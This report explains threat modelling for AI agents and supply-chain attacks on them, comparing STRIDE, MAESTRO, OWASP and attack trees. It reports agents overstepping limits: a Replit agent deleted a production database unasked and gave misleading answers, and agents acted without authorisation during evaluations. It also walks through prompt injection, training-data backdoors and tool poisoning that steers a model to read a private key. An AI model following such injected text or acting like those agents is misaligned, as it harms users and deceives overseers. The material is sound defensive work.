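STRIDE-per-element relies on each part of a system having a single type. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, a blog post by the security firm Bishop Fox, objects that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. One part of the system may treat it as a trusted insider while another has to treat it as a possible attacker. For instance, the support agent's harness is drawn as a process, but it also holds customers' text during a task and makes requests to the refund agent much as a user would.

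*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) adds that trust boundaries become dynamic, because the model decides during a task whether to read a file, query a database or send data outside. This is only partly right, because the harness determines which tools are available. A diagram can therefore show every boundary the agent could cross, but not which ones it will cross for a given message.

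A stronger objection is that STRIDE examines parts one at a time. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, imagines a review of a company's AI assistant. The mailbox requires a login, a filter screens retrieved documents, only authorised people can reach the model, and the tools are on an approved list. Every part passes the review, yet EchoLeak, a critical vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot, could still leak data without the user clicking anything, because each step of the attack looked legitimate. Schneider says such reviews miss hostile text that takes effect later, chains of cause and effect, and harmful sequences of permitted actions. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), a study of a network-monitoring agent, likewise argues that STRIDE cannot follow a threat through memory, planning and tool use.

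The last objection to STRIDE is that it may lead teams to overlook accidents. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent can cause the kind of damage that used to require an attacker. Kohnfelder and Garg, who invented STRIDE, allowed for this by defining a threat as a possible event, "malicious or not". But category names such as "spoofing" and "tampering" suggest a culprit, so a team using them may not ask what the model could delete by mistake.

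### Testing both sides on prompt injection

Bishop Fox replies that AI breaks the assumption of fixed roles, not STRIDE itself. In its example, an agent for booking business travel only looks up approved vendors and employees' travel profiles. Replacing it with an ordinary program would hardly change the threats, so STRIDE is sufficient for this agent. The post isn't entirely consistent, because it also says STRIDE "breaks down" for agents.

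Prompt injection is a good test because it fits three of the six categories. Suppose an email to the support agent contains a fake company note saying that the customer is owed 50 euros:

- It is spoofing, because the customer's text poses as the company's. The fix is to keep proof of approval out of the text the model reads.
- It is tampering, because the note changes the instructions the model follows. The fix is to restrict what enters the context.
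- It is elevation of privilege, because the customer obtains a payment only the company may authorise. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), which redefines the six categories for AI systems, puts jailbreaking here, meaning getting a model to ignore its restrictions. The fix is to restrict what the agent can do for that customer.

So STRIDE doesn't miss prompt injection, and Bishop Fox is right about the categories. But per-element analysis doesn't link the three entries, which may appear under different parts of the diagram as if they were unrelated. Schneider concedes that applying STRIDE to the whole attack path would expose an attack like EchoLeak, so his objection is to the usual per-element procedure. Prompt injection always involves an attacker, so it can't settle the objection about accidents.

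### ASTRIDE adds a seventh category

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a category to STRIDE, "A", for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, context poisoning, unsafe tool calls and subverted reasoning. An analyst applying the category by hand asks one more question about each relevant part. For the support agent's five processes, this would raise the number of questions from 97 to 102.

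The extra question is a useful reminder for people new to agents, but it produces duplicates because prompt injection already fits three categories. The label "A" also gives little indication of which fix is needed.

Most of the paper is about automating the analysis. Three models that can read images each examine a diagram of the system, and a fourth combines their findings. Training the image models took 27 minutes and used part of a set of about 1,200 automatically generated examples. Their error was up to three times as high on validation examples as on training examples, and the researchers acknowledge signs of overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely to handle new ones well.

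In one comparison, a model identified only prompt injection before training, but also identified context poisoning and unsafe tool calls afterwards. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the training examples had the same kinds of labels, so the model would probably produce more of them whether or not they were correct. The paper claims a significant improvement in accuracy but doesn't report how many threats the system missed or got wrong. A team can use the seventh category, but doesn't yet have good reason to replace an analyst with the software.

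### MAESTRO works through seven layers

Huang (2025) introduced MAESTRO in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. He argues that STRIDE doesn't prompt analysts to consider harmful interactions between agents or attacks on machine learning, such as poisoning training data. With MAESTRO, the analyst assigns the system's parts to seven layers, considers typical threats to each layer, and then looks for attacks that pass from one layer to another.

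| Layer | In the support agent | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The hosted model | Someone poisons the model's training data |
| 2. Data operations | The customer database and memory | A false note changes later answers |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The harness and its software libraries | A compromised library runs an attacker's code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The company's servers and the keys on them | An intruder steals the payment key |
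| 5. Evaluation and observability | The log and any tests | The log exposes customers' data |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that apply to all the other layers | An AI system that looks for attacks fails to notice one |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The refund agent and outside services | An impostor poses as the refund agent |

The layers draw attention to things that the support agent's diagram omits, such as the servers and the model's training. But they also produce a long list of threats. Bishop Fox gives 50 common ones across the seven layers, and many won't apply. For example, all seven threats in layer 6 concern AI agents used as security tools, which the support agent doesn't have.

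The layers also overlap, much like STRIDE's categories. Bishop Fox places an agent with too much access to approval data in layer 6 in one example and layer 4 in another. The overlap does little harm if the team uses the layers to check for missed threats, but it makes counts of threats per layer unreliable.

Leath and Huang built MAESTRO into TITO, a program that scans source code. In an agent with five kinds of tools, TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats, and recommended 204 mitigations. More usefully, it traced a path from a user's message through the model to tools that could run commands and send data outside, with no permission check on the way. Because TITO only reads code, it covers MAESTRO's layers 1 to 3. Leath and Huang are describing their own tool, and they don't compare its findings with an independent analysis.

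Teams should record which version of MAESTRO they use. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, has ten layers.

### The OWASP list as a checklist

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors. The analyst asks how each of the ten entries could occur in the system. The descriptions below follow *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the project's leaders.

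| Entry | Meaning | In the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hostile text redirects the agent to someone else's goal | An email leads the model to request an undue refund |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | The lookup tool fetches a stranger's order |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acquires authority it shouldn't have | The harness can use the refund tool's key |
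| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A poisoned or fake outside component changes the agent's behaviour | The mail server supplies a hostile tool description |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent generates or runs harmful code | No tool runs code, so this doesn't apply |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information influences later tasks | A false refund policy enters the shared memory |
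| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or repeats messages between agents | Another program sends a refund request as the harness |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | One false note affects hundreds of conversations |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | The employee accepts the model's reason for a refund |
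| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose | The model requests refunds that nobody asked for |

The support agent's team had already found most of these threats. The main addition is the last entry, because every threat in the team's STRIDE table has a human attacker.

The list is quick to use, but it has no separate entry for repudiation or for attacks that run up costs. A team that relied on it alone could miss the refund agent's failure to record who approved a payment. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) also gives the GitHub case as an example of a supply-chain vulnerability, although that attack used an official server with no bug in it. A team that only vetted its suppliers would still be open to the same attack.

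Ticking off entries can also create false confidence in an audit. Schneider describes an OWASP document that matches the ten entries to the requirements of AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. The document warns that a match shows only that a requirement is relevant to a risk, not that it is enough to address it. It also identifies eight gaps in the standard, including the lack of a requirement for a way to shut down a compromised agent. Schneider found that this requirement was still missing after the standard's July 2026 revision.

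### Starting from the attacker's goal

Scenario methods start with the harm and work backwards. Schneider recommends writing each goal as a sentence that states who the attacker is, what they want and what damage would follow. The analyst then traces the attack through the agent's inputs, planning, tools, memory and messages to other agents.

For the most serious scenarios, the analyst draws an attack tree. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the steps that lead to it branch below. Some steps are alternatives, so the attacker needs only one of them, while others must all succeed.

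MATRA, the method that Van hamme and colleagues propose, starts with the business's own assets. The owner of the system rates how bad it would be if someone disclosed, altered or blocked access to each one. The analyst then divides each serious outcome into objectives and lists the possible routes to each objective. If ℓᵢⱼ is the likelihood that route j achieves objective i, the likelihood of the whole attack is

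L = minᵢ maxⱼ ℓᵢⱼ.

The formula takes the easiest route to each objective and then the hardest of those routes, because the attacker has to achieve every objective.

Van hamme and colleagues tried this on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In their scenario, a developer uses it for work that includes answering customers' emails, and a malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment to obtain other customers' records. The attacker has to manipulate the model and get the data out. The researchers rated the risk at 9, the highest score. Cutting off the assistant's command-line tool from the network blocked one way out, but the data could still leave by email or in the web address of an image, so the score stayed at 9. It fell to 3 only when they also assumed limits on email recipients and a filter for links.

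These scores come from expert judgement, not from attacks on a running system. Van hamme and colleagues also acknowledge that their formula may underestimate risk when several moderately likely routes interact, and that a tree can only include attacks the analyst knows about.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) extends the approach by adding defences to the trees, attaching each one to the attack step it makes harder. It uses separate trees for attacks that interfere with medical procedures, leak health records or disrupt access to a healthcare system. *ATAG* (2025) automates part of the work by adding rules about agents to an existing program that generates attack graphs, which show how attack steps can combine. The paper applies the method to two multi-agent systems.

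### One threat through all four methods

The team's STRIDE table lists the false refund policy as tampering with memory. This attack is a good test because it passes through several parts of the system and takes effect later.

| Method | What the analyst does | What it adds to the STRIDE entry | Extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRIDE's seventh category | Files the threat under "A" as context poisoning | Little, unless the team had overlooked the memory | Five more questions |
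| MAESTRO | Places the memory in layer 2 and follows the note into other layers | Layer 5 prompts the team to check whether the log shows which email produced the note | Up to 50 typical threats to consider |
| OWASP list | Matches the threat to ASI06 and checks the other entries | ASI09 draws attention to the employee, who may approve a larger refund because the note looks like company policy | Ten entries to check |
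| Attack tree | Works backwards from the undue refunds | It shows which safeguards would stop the attack | One tree for each serious goal, with a rating for every route |

The attack tree takes the most thought per threat. Suppose the team rates each route from 1 (unlikely) to 3 (likely):

- The false policy can enter memory through an email (3) or a hostile tool description (1).
- The note can enter a later conversation through the shared memory (3).
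- The refund agent can pay automatically (3) or after an employee's approval (2).

The overall likelihood is

L = min(max(3, 1), 3, max(3, 2)) = 3.

Stricter reviews by employees might reduce the last rating from 2 to 1, but L would stay at 3 because automatic refunds would still be possible. If the harness accepted only fixed fields in notes, the ratings for both routes into memory might fall to 1, and L would then fall to 1 too. The company should therefore fix the memory first. This fix wouldn't affect an email that leads to a refund without a note, so that attack needs its own branch.

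For this threat, the OWASP list adds the most for the least work, and the tree helps most in choosing a fix. This is one example, and most of the evidence for these methods is also worked examples. The best experimental support for scenarios is still Tuma and colleagues' test of eSTRIDE on ordinary systems.

### Harm without an outside attacker

In an example from Van hamme and colleagues, a developer makes a routine request and the model writes a database command without the condition that should limit which records it changes. The command corrupts customers' bookings and triggers mistaken refunds. In their assessment, giving the agent read-only access to the database reduces the risk from 6 to 3. The support agent uses its database only to look up orders, so its company could make the same change with almost no loss of function. But the agent also has to pay refunds, so the company needs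 payment limits that work for mistakes as well as fraud.

An agent can also satisfy the wording of a request and still do the wrong thing. In Bishop Fox's travel example, a user asks for the cheapest flight on a certain date, and the agent books that date in a later year because the ticket costs less. The user can contribute to such errors, for instance by writing the day and month in an order the agent doesn't expect.

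The best-known accident involved a coding agent from Replit, a company that provides software development tools. According to Sotiropoulos, the agent carried out a maintenance task that nobody had given it, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. OWASP lists the case under Rogue Agents, an entry that also covers agents under an attacker's control. Denying an agent permission to delete the database prevents a repeat whether or not an attacker controls the agent. The misleading answers are a reason to check what an agent did in the harness's log instead of relying on the agent's own account.

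In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had acted on other organisations' systems without authorisation during evaluations. A threat model therefore has to consider what an agent might do to complete its task, even if nobody is trying to misdirect it.

### Listing the agent as a source of threat

The simplest way to include such harm is to add the agent to the list of possible attackers. Bishop Fox reports that some organisations begin by assuming their agents are insider threats, like employees who misuse legitimate access. Schneider recommends recording what each agent can reach, its privileges and the trust boundaries it sits on. The team then considers what happens if the agent goes wrong by itself and what happens if an attacker hijacks it.

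Mistakes need a separate entry because the team has to rate them differently. In MATRA, the team rates an attack by comparing the attacker's skill with the skill the attack requires. That comparison doesn't apply to mistakes, so the team estimates how likely the mistake is and whether existing safeguards would stop it.

The support agent's list could include these entries:

| Cause | What happens | Safeguard |
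|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The model misreads 15 euros as 50 and requests the larger amount | Code compares the request with the order record |
| Exceeding instructions | The company tells the model to resolve complaints quickly, and it requests refunds for customers who only asked about delivery | The customer has to select "refund" on a form |
| Hijacking | A hostile email leads the model to request refunds | Code limits refunds per customer and per day |

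The daily limit would contain the damage from all three causes.

### Choosing a method

For a small agent that reads only trusted text and cannot change anything or send data outside, STRIDE-per-element and the OWASP list are enough. If an agent reads text from strangers, handles private data or can do something irreversible, the team should also draw an attack tree for every loss that would seriously hurt the organisation or its customers. At least one tree should treat the agent itself as the source of the threat.

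MAESTRO is worth the extra work when a system has several agents or when different teams manage the model, the servers and the monitoring, because nobody is likely to know every layer well. Attack trees are worth building when the stakes are high, even for a single agent with one or two tools.

The support agent needs STRIDE, the OWASP list and three trees, one each for refund fraud, customer data leaks and mistaken payments. The system doesn't need a full MAESTRO analysis because it has only two agents and one company is responsible for most of it, but the team should still check the layers that its diagram leaves out.

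## Listing what the agent depends on

A data-flow diagram doesn't show where each part of the system came from. The support agent's diagram shows the harness as a single box, but the harness contains an open-source framework, the packages the framework needs, and a skill for reading PDF attachments that a developer found in a public collection. Anyone who wrote one of these components could change how the harness behaves without sending it an email, and no arrow in the diagram shows this influence.

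The team therefore needs an inventory of everything that shapes the agent's behaviour, to identify the people who can change the agent itself. The list of writers for each flow covers only the people who can put text into the agent while it works.

### Working through the layers

An agent's supply chain has eight layers, and the team can work through them in order.

| Layer | What to list | Where to look |
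|---|---|---|
| Model | The model and the company that runs it | The harness's settings and the contract |
| Intermediary | Any service that passes calls on to the model | The web address to which the harness sends model calls |
| Framework and packages | The agent framework, its packages, and the packages that those need in turn (transitive dependencies) | The lock file, which records the versions the build installed |
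| Tool servers | Servers on the company's machines and remote ones | The harness's settings and start-up scripts |
| Skills | Instructions and scripts | Every folder from which the agent loads skills |
| Prompts and instruction files | Standing instructions, templates and any files the agent reads as guidance | The code repository |
| Retrieved data | Databases, document collections and websites | The data-flow diagram |
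| Registries | The services that deliver packages, skills and tool servers | Download addresses in the build and start-up scripts |

Teams can easily miss an intermediary because it may appear only as a web address in the settings. Yet it receives the whole context and could alter both the text sent to the model and the tool calls returned by it.

Skills are also hard to find, because agents keep them in different folders. *@skills* (2026) counts 54 different project-level folders for the same skill format across the 75 agents that one installer supports. Applications also group skills differently. In Claude Code, one plugin can bundle skills with tool servers and other extensions, so one entry in the plugin list may stand for several components. The team has to open each plugin and list its contents separately.

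### Five questions about each component

For every item, the team records the answers to five questions:

- Who supplies it?
- Which version is it, or what is its hash?
- Does it load when the company builds the agent, when the agent starts, or in the middle of a task?
- Who can change it without the company's consent?
- What can it reach?

The fourth answer includes people besides the supplier. Anyone who takes over the supplier's publishing account can release a new version, and whoever runs the registry can replace the file. The company consents to a change when someone there decides to install it, but automatic updates install changes without that decision.

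The team can't rely on a component's own description to learn what the component can do. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers declare their tools' inputs and outputs, but not what access the tools need. A server described as searching files might also run arbitrary commands. Skills for OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, run with all of the agent's system privileges. The team should therefore record what the account and machine that run the component allow it to do. If the component is text, the team should record which tools the model can call after reading it.

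### Components that load after the build

Many teams generate their list of components when they build the program. That list stays accurate for anything the build installed, because those files don't change until the next build. But if a component loads at start-up, the list can be wrong about it as soon as the agent restarts, and if it loads during a task, the list can be wrong by the time the agent handles its next email.

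Suppose the company builds the support agent once a month and restarts it every night. A tool server that the agent downloads at start-up could change 30 times before anyone makes a new list. Remote servers can change faster still. With the five-minute lifetime in the MCP specification's sample response, a server could supply

24 × 60 / 5 = 288

different lists in a day.

The agent may also acquire components after the list is made. *AgentFlow* (2026), which derives an agent's dependencies from its source code, notes that agents can discover, install and call third-party tools and skills during execution. Source code can show that an agent is able to install skills, but not which ones it will install. Updates raise the same problem for skills already in use. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, warn that a changed skill may enter later runs without review, while the agent's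 owners still trust it because they trusted the first version.

The remedy is a second list, which the harness writes as it runs. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a bill of materials for each run that records separately which skills were installed, which the model could see, and which it activated. If a skill turned out to be hostile, the support agent's company could then search for the conversations that used it instead of rereading 500 emails for every day since the skill was installed. The drawback is the work of collecting and matching records from several systems.

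A modest version would suit the support agent. At start-up, the harness logs the version and hash of each component it loads. During a task, it logs the model version that the provider reports and the hash of every tool description and skill that enters the context.

### The support agent's component table

The table covers the support agent's five main components. "Tonight" means before tomorrow's first email, without anyone at the company doing more than allowing the usual restart.

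| Component | Supplier | Version or hash | When it loads | What it can reach | Could an outsider change it tonight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The model provider | A general model name, no hash | Mid-task, at every call | Every tool call and reply | Yes, the provider could |
| Open-source framework | A volunteer project and the authors of its packages | An exact version of the framework, but the newest packages at each build | Build | Everything the harness can reach | No, but the packages' authors could affect the next build |
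| Mail tool server | A small software company | The latest version, not recorded | Start-up | All the mail, and the harness's machine | Yes, its maker could, or anyone with the maker's publishing account |
| PDF skill | A developer who shares it in a public collection | Not recorded, with automatic updates on | Mid-task, when an email has a PDF attached | The context, and the harness's machine through a script | Yes, its author could, or anyone with the author's account |
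| Refund tool | The company | An exact version of the company's code | Build | The payment provider | No |

People outside the company could change three of the five components at any time. The company would want to know about such changes even if it trusts its suppliers. For example, a model provider might release an update that improves most answers but also makes the model quicker to request refunds.

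The mail server and the skill deserve attention first. Both are programs from small suppliers and run on the company's own machine, and the company doesn't know which version of either it ran yesterday. The framework can access at least as much, but changes to its packages arrive only with a new build, when someone could check them.

The remaining layers are quicker to list. The support agent calls its model directly, so it has no intermediary. Only employees can edit the standing instructions, but customers can change the retrieved data, as the list of writers shows. The mail server and the framework's packages come from the same registry, so someone who controlled that registry could affect two rows of the table. If the refund tool uses outside packages, they need entries too.

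While filling in the table, the team finds two mistakes in its earlier work. It had drawn the mail server outside the company box, believing that the maker ran it. The start-up script shows that the harness's machine downloads and runs the server. The trust boundary should stay where it is, because the maker still decides what the code does, but that code may be able to read any keys stored on the machine. The team had also dismissed "Unexpected Code Execution", an entry in the OWASP list presented by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, because none of the agent's tools runs code. But the harness runs a script from the PDF skill to extract text from attachments, so the entry applies.

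### What a bill of materials records

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components, with their versions and suppliers. For software it is usually called an SBOM. When someone reports a flaw in a package, a company can search its SBOMs to find which of its programs contain that package.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency published in July with 17 partner organisations, sets out what such a list should contain. Each component needs a name, producer, version, licence, at least one standard identifier, a hash and the algorithm that produced it, and its relationship to the components that depend on it. The list should include transitive dependencies at every depth. The list's author should state whether any missing information is unknown or withheld.

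These rules work well for the support agent's framework but less well for the rest of the table. CISA lets SBOM authors leave out files that aren't code, although they may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. An agent's SBOM could therefore meet every minimum without mentioning the standing instructions or the text of a skill. The hash also has to come from the component's executable file, and the company never receives the hosted model's file, so it can only write "unknown" for that hash.

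CISA also asks for a new SBOM with every version, but acknowledges that online services may change so often that the lists would overwhelm both their producers and recipients.

### CycloneDX and SPDX

CycloneDX and SPDX are two widely used file formats for SBOMs. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines CycloneDX 1.7, which can describe services and machine-learning models as well as packages. A service entry can name the provider and classify the data involved, according to OWASP CycloneDX, the project behind the format. SPDX added profiles for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, released in 2024.

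| Component | What the formats can record | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Its name, producer, version and documentation | Proof that the provider is running that version |
| Tool server | The package's version and hash, or the remote service and its provider | The tool descriptions it sends today |
| Skill | A name, version and hash, if someone lists it | What its instructions lead the model to do |
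| Prompt template | A file with a hash, if someone lists it | The same |

As Badhe and Tiwari point out, ordinary supply-chain checks can confirm that a skill's package is intact, but can't assess how a model will interpret its description.

Several researchers have proposed bills of materials for agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes adding system prompts, the initial contents of memory, and tool servers to the usual list, but only as a concept, without supporting software. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) suggests recording each tool's name, description and high-risk arguments, along with any approval step.

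*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a format that also records what the agent may do, including its permissions, the reach of its credentials and the actions that need approval. Dutta and Moharir compared formats on 16 capabilities they chose themselves. Theirs scored 14, against 1.0 for an ordinary SBOM, 1.5 for an AI bill of materials and 2.0 for a machine-learning one. Because they chose the capabilities, the size of the gap means little, but the other formats do lack fields that theirs includes.

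Their software also compares two versions of an agent's bill of materials. It identified all 33 changes that they planted, such as a new tool or a removed approval step. Because they planted the changes in the bills themselves, the test doesn't show that the software would detect a change to a tool server whose entry stayed the same. A person or program would first have to update the entry.

CycloneDX may soon cover some of this. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* describes a version due in autumn 2026, with approval by Ecma, the standards body, expected in December. It will record which tools an agent may call, where a person must approve an action, and what the agent did. It will also hold trust boundaries, data flows and STRIDE threat models, so a team could exchange its diagram and its inventory in one format. Until software supports the new version, the support agent's team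 can generate an ordinary SBOM for the packages and keep the prompts, skills and tool descriptions in a separate table with their hashes.

### What official guidance and EU law ask for

CISA had said by 2023 that software bills of materials should include AI models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which groups the information to include into seven clusters: the bill of materials itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators.

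The guidance has no element specifically for prompts, skills or tool descriptions. A team could list a tool server among the system's components, and the guidance gives outside services and protocols between agents as examples of data flows. The group considered adding an element for an agent's autonomy, because this affects how much damage a compromise could do, but left it out. The guidance is voluntary, though a law firm's briefing, Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), says it could help organisations meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act.

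The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes SBOMs compulsory for many products. It covers hardware and software made available on the EU market that connects to a device or network, as McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, according to Ireland's NCSC's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The SBOM duty starts on 11 December 2027. noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* says manufacturers will then need an SBOM in a commonly used, machine-readable format that covers at least the top-level dependencies.

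That minimum is much lower than CISA's. A product built like the support agent would have to list its framework but not the packages that framework depends on, where an outsider's change may be hardest to notice. The company uses the support agent itself and doesn't sell it, so the duty would probably fall on commercial suppliers such as the mail server's maker. The Act places the SBOM in the manufacturer's technical documentation, which customers may not automatically receive. The company should therefore ask in the contract for the SBOM, the full list of packages, and notice of changes to tool descriptions.

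## Attacks through models, software packages and tool servers

The component table shows that outsiders could change three of the support agent's five main components today. The method depends on the component. A package runs as ordinary code, a model only produces text, and a tool server can do harm through both its code and the descriptions it sends. For each route, the team should know what the attacker needs beforehand and what evidence the attack would leave.

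### Models

| Route | Precondition | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe model file | The company loads a downloaded model in a format that can contain code | Loading the model starts another program or opens a network connection |
| Poisoned training data | The attacker's documents enter the training data | The model behaves differently when a certain phrase appears |
| Dishonest intermediary | The agent reaches its model through another company's service | The harness receives tool calls that the model didn't produce |

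Some file formats for models can hold program code as well as the model's weights. The best known is pickle, Python's format for saving objects, which can run commands when a program loads the file. In February 2024, the security vendor JFrog reported a model on Hugging Face whose file gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded it. The attack works even if nobody uses the model after loading it. A company that uses a hosted model avoids this risk because it never receives the file.

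Poisoned training data can give a model a hidden reaction to a trigger phrase. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed in October 2025 that 250 documents were enough, whether the model had 600 million or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), even though those documents made up a much smaller share of the larger models' training data. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the experiment doesn't show that so few documents could make a much larger model misuse a tool. Still, ordinary testing would probably miss such a reaction, because testers are unlikely to use the phrase.

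An attacker who cannot reach the training data may be able to poison the documents an agent looks up. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites an experiment in which attackers hid five hostile texts per question among millions of documents and succeeded 90% of the time.

Intermediaries forward calls to several model providers, often at a lower price. Encryption doesn't stop them from altering a tool call, because it protects only the connections to and from the intermediary. In 2026, Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 428 such services and found nine that inserted malicious code into responses. The harness normally has nothing to compare a response with, so it can't detect the change. A company can at least send a planted password through the service and watch for attempts to use it.

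### Software packages

| Route | Precondition | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked publishing account | The attacker has a maintainer's password or publishing token | A release appears outside the project's usual process |
| Look-alike name | Someone mistypes or misremembers a package's name | The publisher isn't the one the developer expected |
| Invented name | A model suggests a package that doesn't exist, and someone installs it unchecked | The package is new, and no established project mentions it |
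| Compromised build system | The attacker can alter the programs that build or publish the package | The package contains code that is missing from its public source |

Many packages can run code during installation, before anyone starts the agent. In February 2026, according to the project's advisory, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of the command-line program for Cline, a coding assistant. Installing that version also installed OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, without asking the user. The maintainers withdrew the release after about eight hours. OpenClaw isn't malware, but an attacker could have used the same token to distribute malware.

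An attack on a build system can begin several steps away from the victim. LiteLLM, a package that several agent frameworks depend on, gives developers one interface to many companies' models. In March 2026, attackers published two versions of it that stole passwords and keys. LiteLLM's maintainers believed the attackers had got in through Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran during its build. A team that reviewed only LiteLLM's public source code would have found nothing wrong, and a package from a compromised build can even carry a valid signature.

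Attackers can use look-alike package names to spread malicious code without breaking into an existing project. In January 2025, someone published packages called "deepseeek" and "deepseekai", which posed as software for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The security vendor Positive Technologies found that the packages collected settings stored on the developer's machine, which often include access keys.

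Models also sometimes suggest packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for a person or agent to install the package. Spracklen and colleagues (2025) generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models didn't exist. Many invented names came up again when the researchers repeated the same request, so an attacker can collect them in advance. The security researcher Bar Lanyado tested the idea by registering an empty package under one invented name, "huggingface-cli". It was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, though automated programs probably accounted for some of the downloads.

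A registry's own mistakes can also expose packages to attack. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, offers Trusted Publishing, which lets a project's build system publish packages without a stored password. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that npm tied this permission to the name of a project's repository, which can change hands, rather than to its permanent identifier. The security vendor Bloom Security found more than 1,500 exposed packages. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it. The article describes no successful attack, although Bloom stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages.

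Bloom also estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer, and close to 350 on some developers' machines. These are a vendor's figures from its own customers. If they are roughly right, few developers probably check each package's name before its code runs.

### Tool servers

| Route | Precondition | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious server | The company installs a server that an attacker wrote | The server reads files or contacts addresses that its job doesn't require |
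| Honest server, later changed | The company accepts new versions without review | The server's code or destination differs from what the company approved |
| Vulnerable connector | Flawed client software connects to a hostile server | The connector starts a program that nobody requested |
| Tool poisoning | A hostile tool description and a useful trusted tool share one context | The agent calls a trusted tool that the user's request didn't need |

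Writing a malicious server takes little skill. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) divides attacks by Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers into 12 categories and describes working test servers for each. It finds that existing scanners give too little protection. In February 2026, the security vendor Straiker reported a real attack in which a copied tool server for Oura's health-tracking rings installed a password-stealing program. The attackers had set up fake GitHub accounts to make the copy look like a genuine project.

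Scanning a tool server's code before installation doesn't always show what it will run. The security vendor Island found 32 servers that download content and then execute it, according to SecurityBrief. This may be legitimate in some cases, but whoever controls the download can change the server's behaviour without releasing a new version.

The best-known rug pull involving a tool server is postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. An independent developer, not Postmark, published it. The early versions did what users expected. In September 2025, the security vendor Koi Security reported that version 1.0.16 had added a line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to the developer. This did not require a change to the tool's description, and the model played no part in the theft, so a filter for prompt injection would not have detected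 it.

Changes to servers are common, which makes the harmful ones hard to spot. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the official MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their advertised information without changing any identifier. Most of these changes were probably harmless, since rewritten descriptions were by far the most common kind. More worryingly, 370 servers had moved to a different internet host under the same name. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client could tell a routine move from a takeover. The registry also does not record tool definitions, so a hostile edit to one would not appear in its version history.

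Software that isn't malicious can also expose a company to attack if it has a bug. The connector mcp-remote lets applications that only support local tool servers use remote ones. When it logs in, it opens a web address supplied by the remote server. Shen and colleagues describe a flaw, CVE-2025-6514, that let a malicious server supply an address that made the connector run commands on the user's computer. They put the number of affected developer environments in the hundreds of thousands. That is probably too high, because JFrog, which found the flaw, counted some 437,000 downloads, and one developer may download a package many times. Version 0.1.16 fixed the bug.

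The model had no influence on this attack either, because the connector acted on the address before any tool call. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating everything a server returns as untrusted before using it in a command. It also reports flaws in shared development kits, and these flaws spread to many projects at once.

### How tool poisoning reaches a trusted tool

A poisoned tool can cause harm without ever running. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, give an example in which an agent has access to a trusted file server and an attacker's server:

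1. The client requests the attacker's list of tools. One of them looks like a security check, and its description contains a rule that the agent must read the user's private key before any file operation.
2. The host puts this description into the context, together with those of the trusted file tools.
3. The user asks the agent to create a file.
4. The model treats the rule as part of the procedure and calls the trusted server's tool for reading files, with the location of the private key as its argument.
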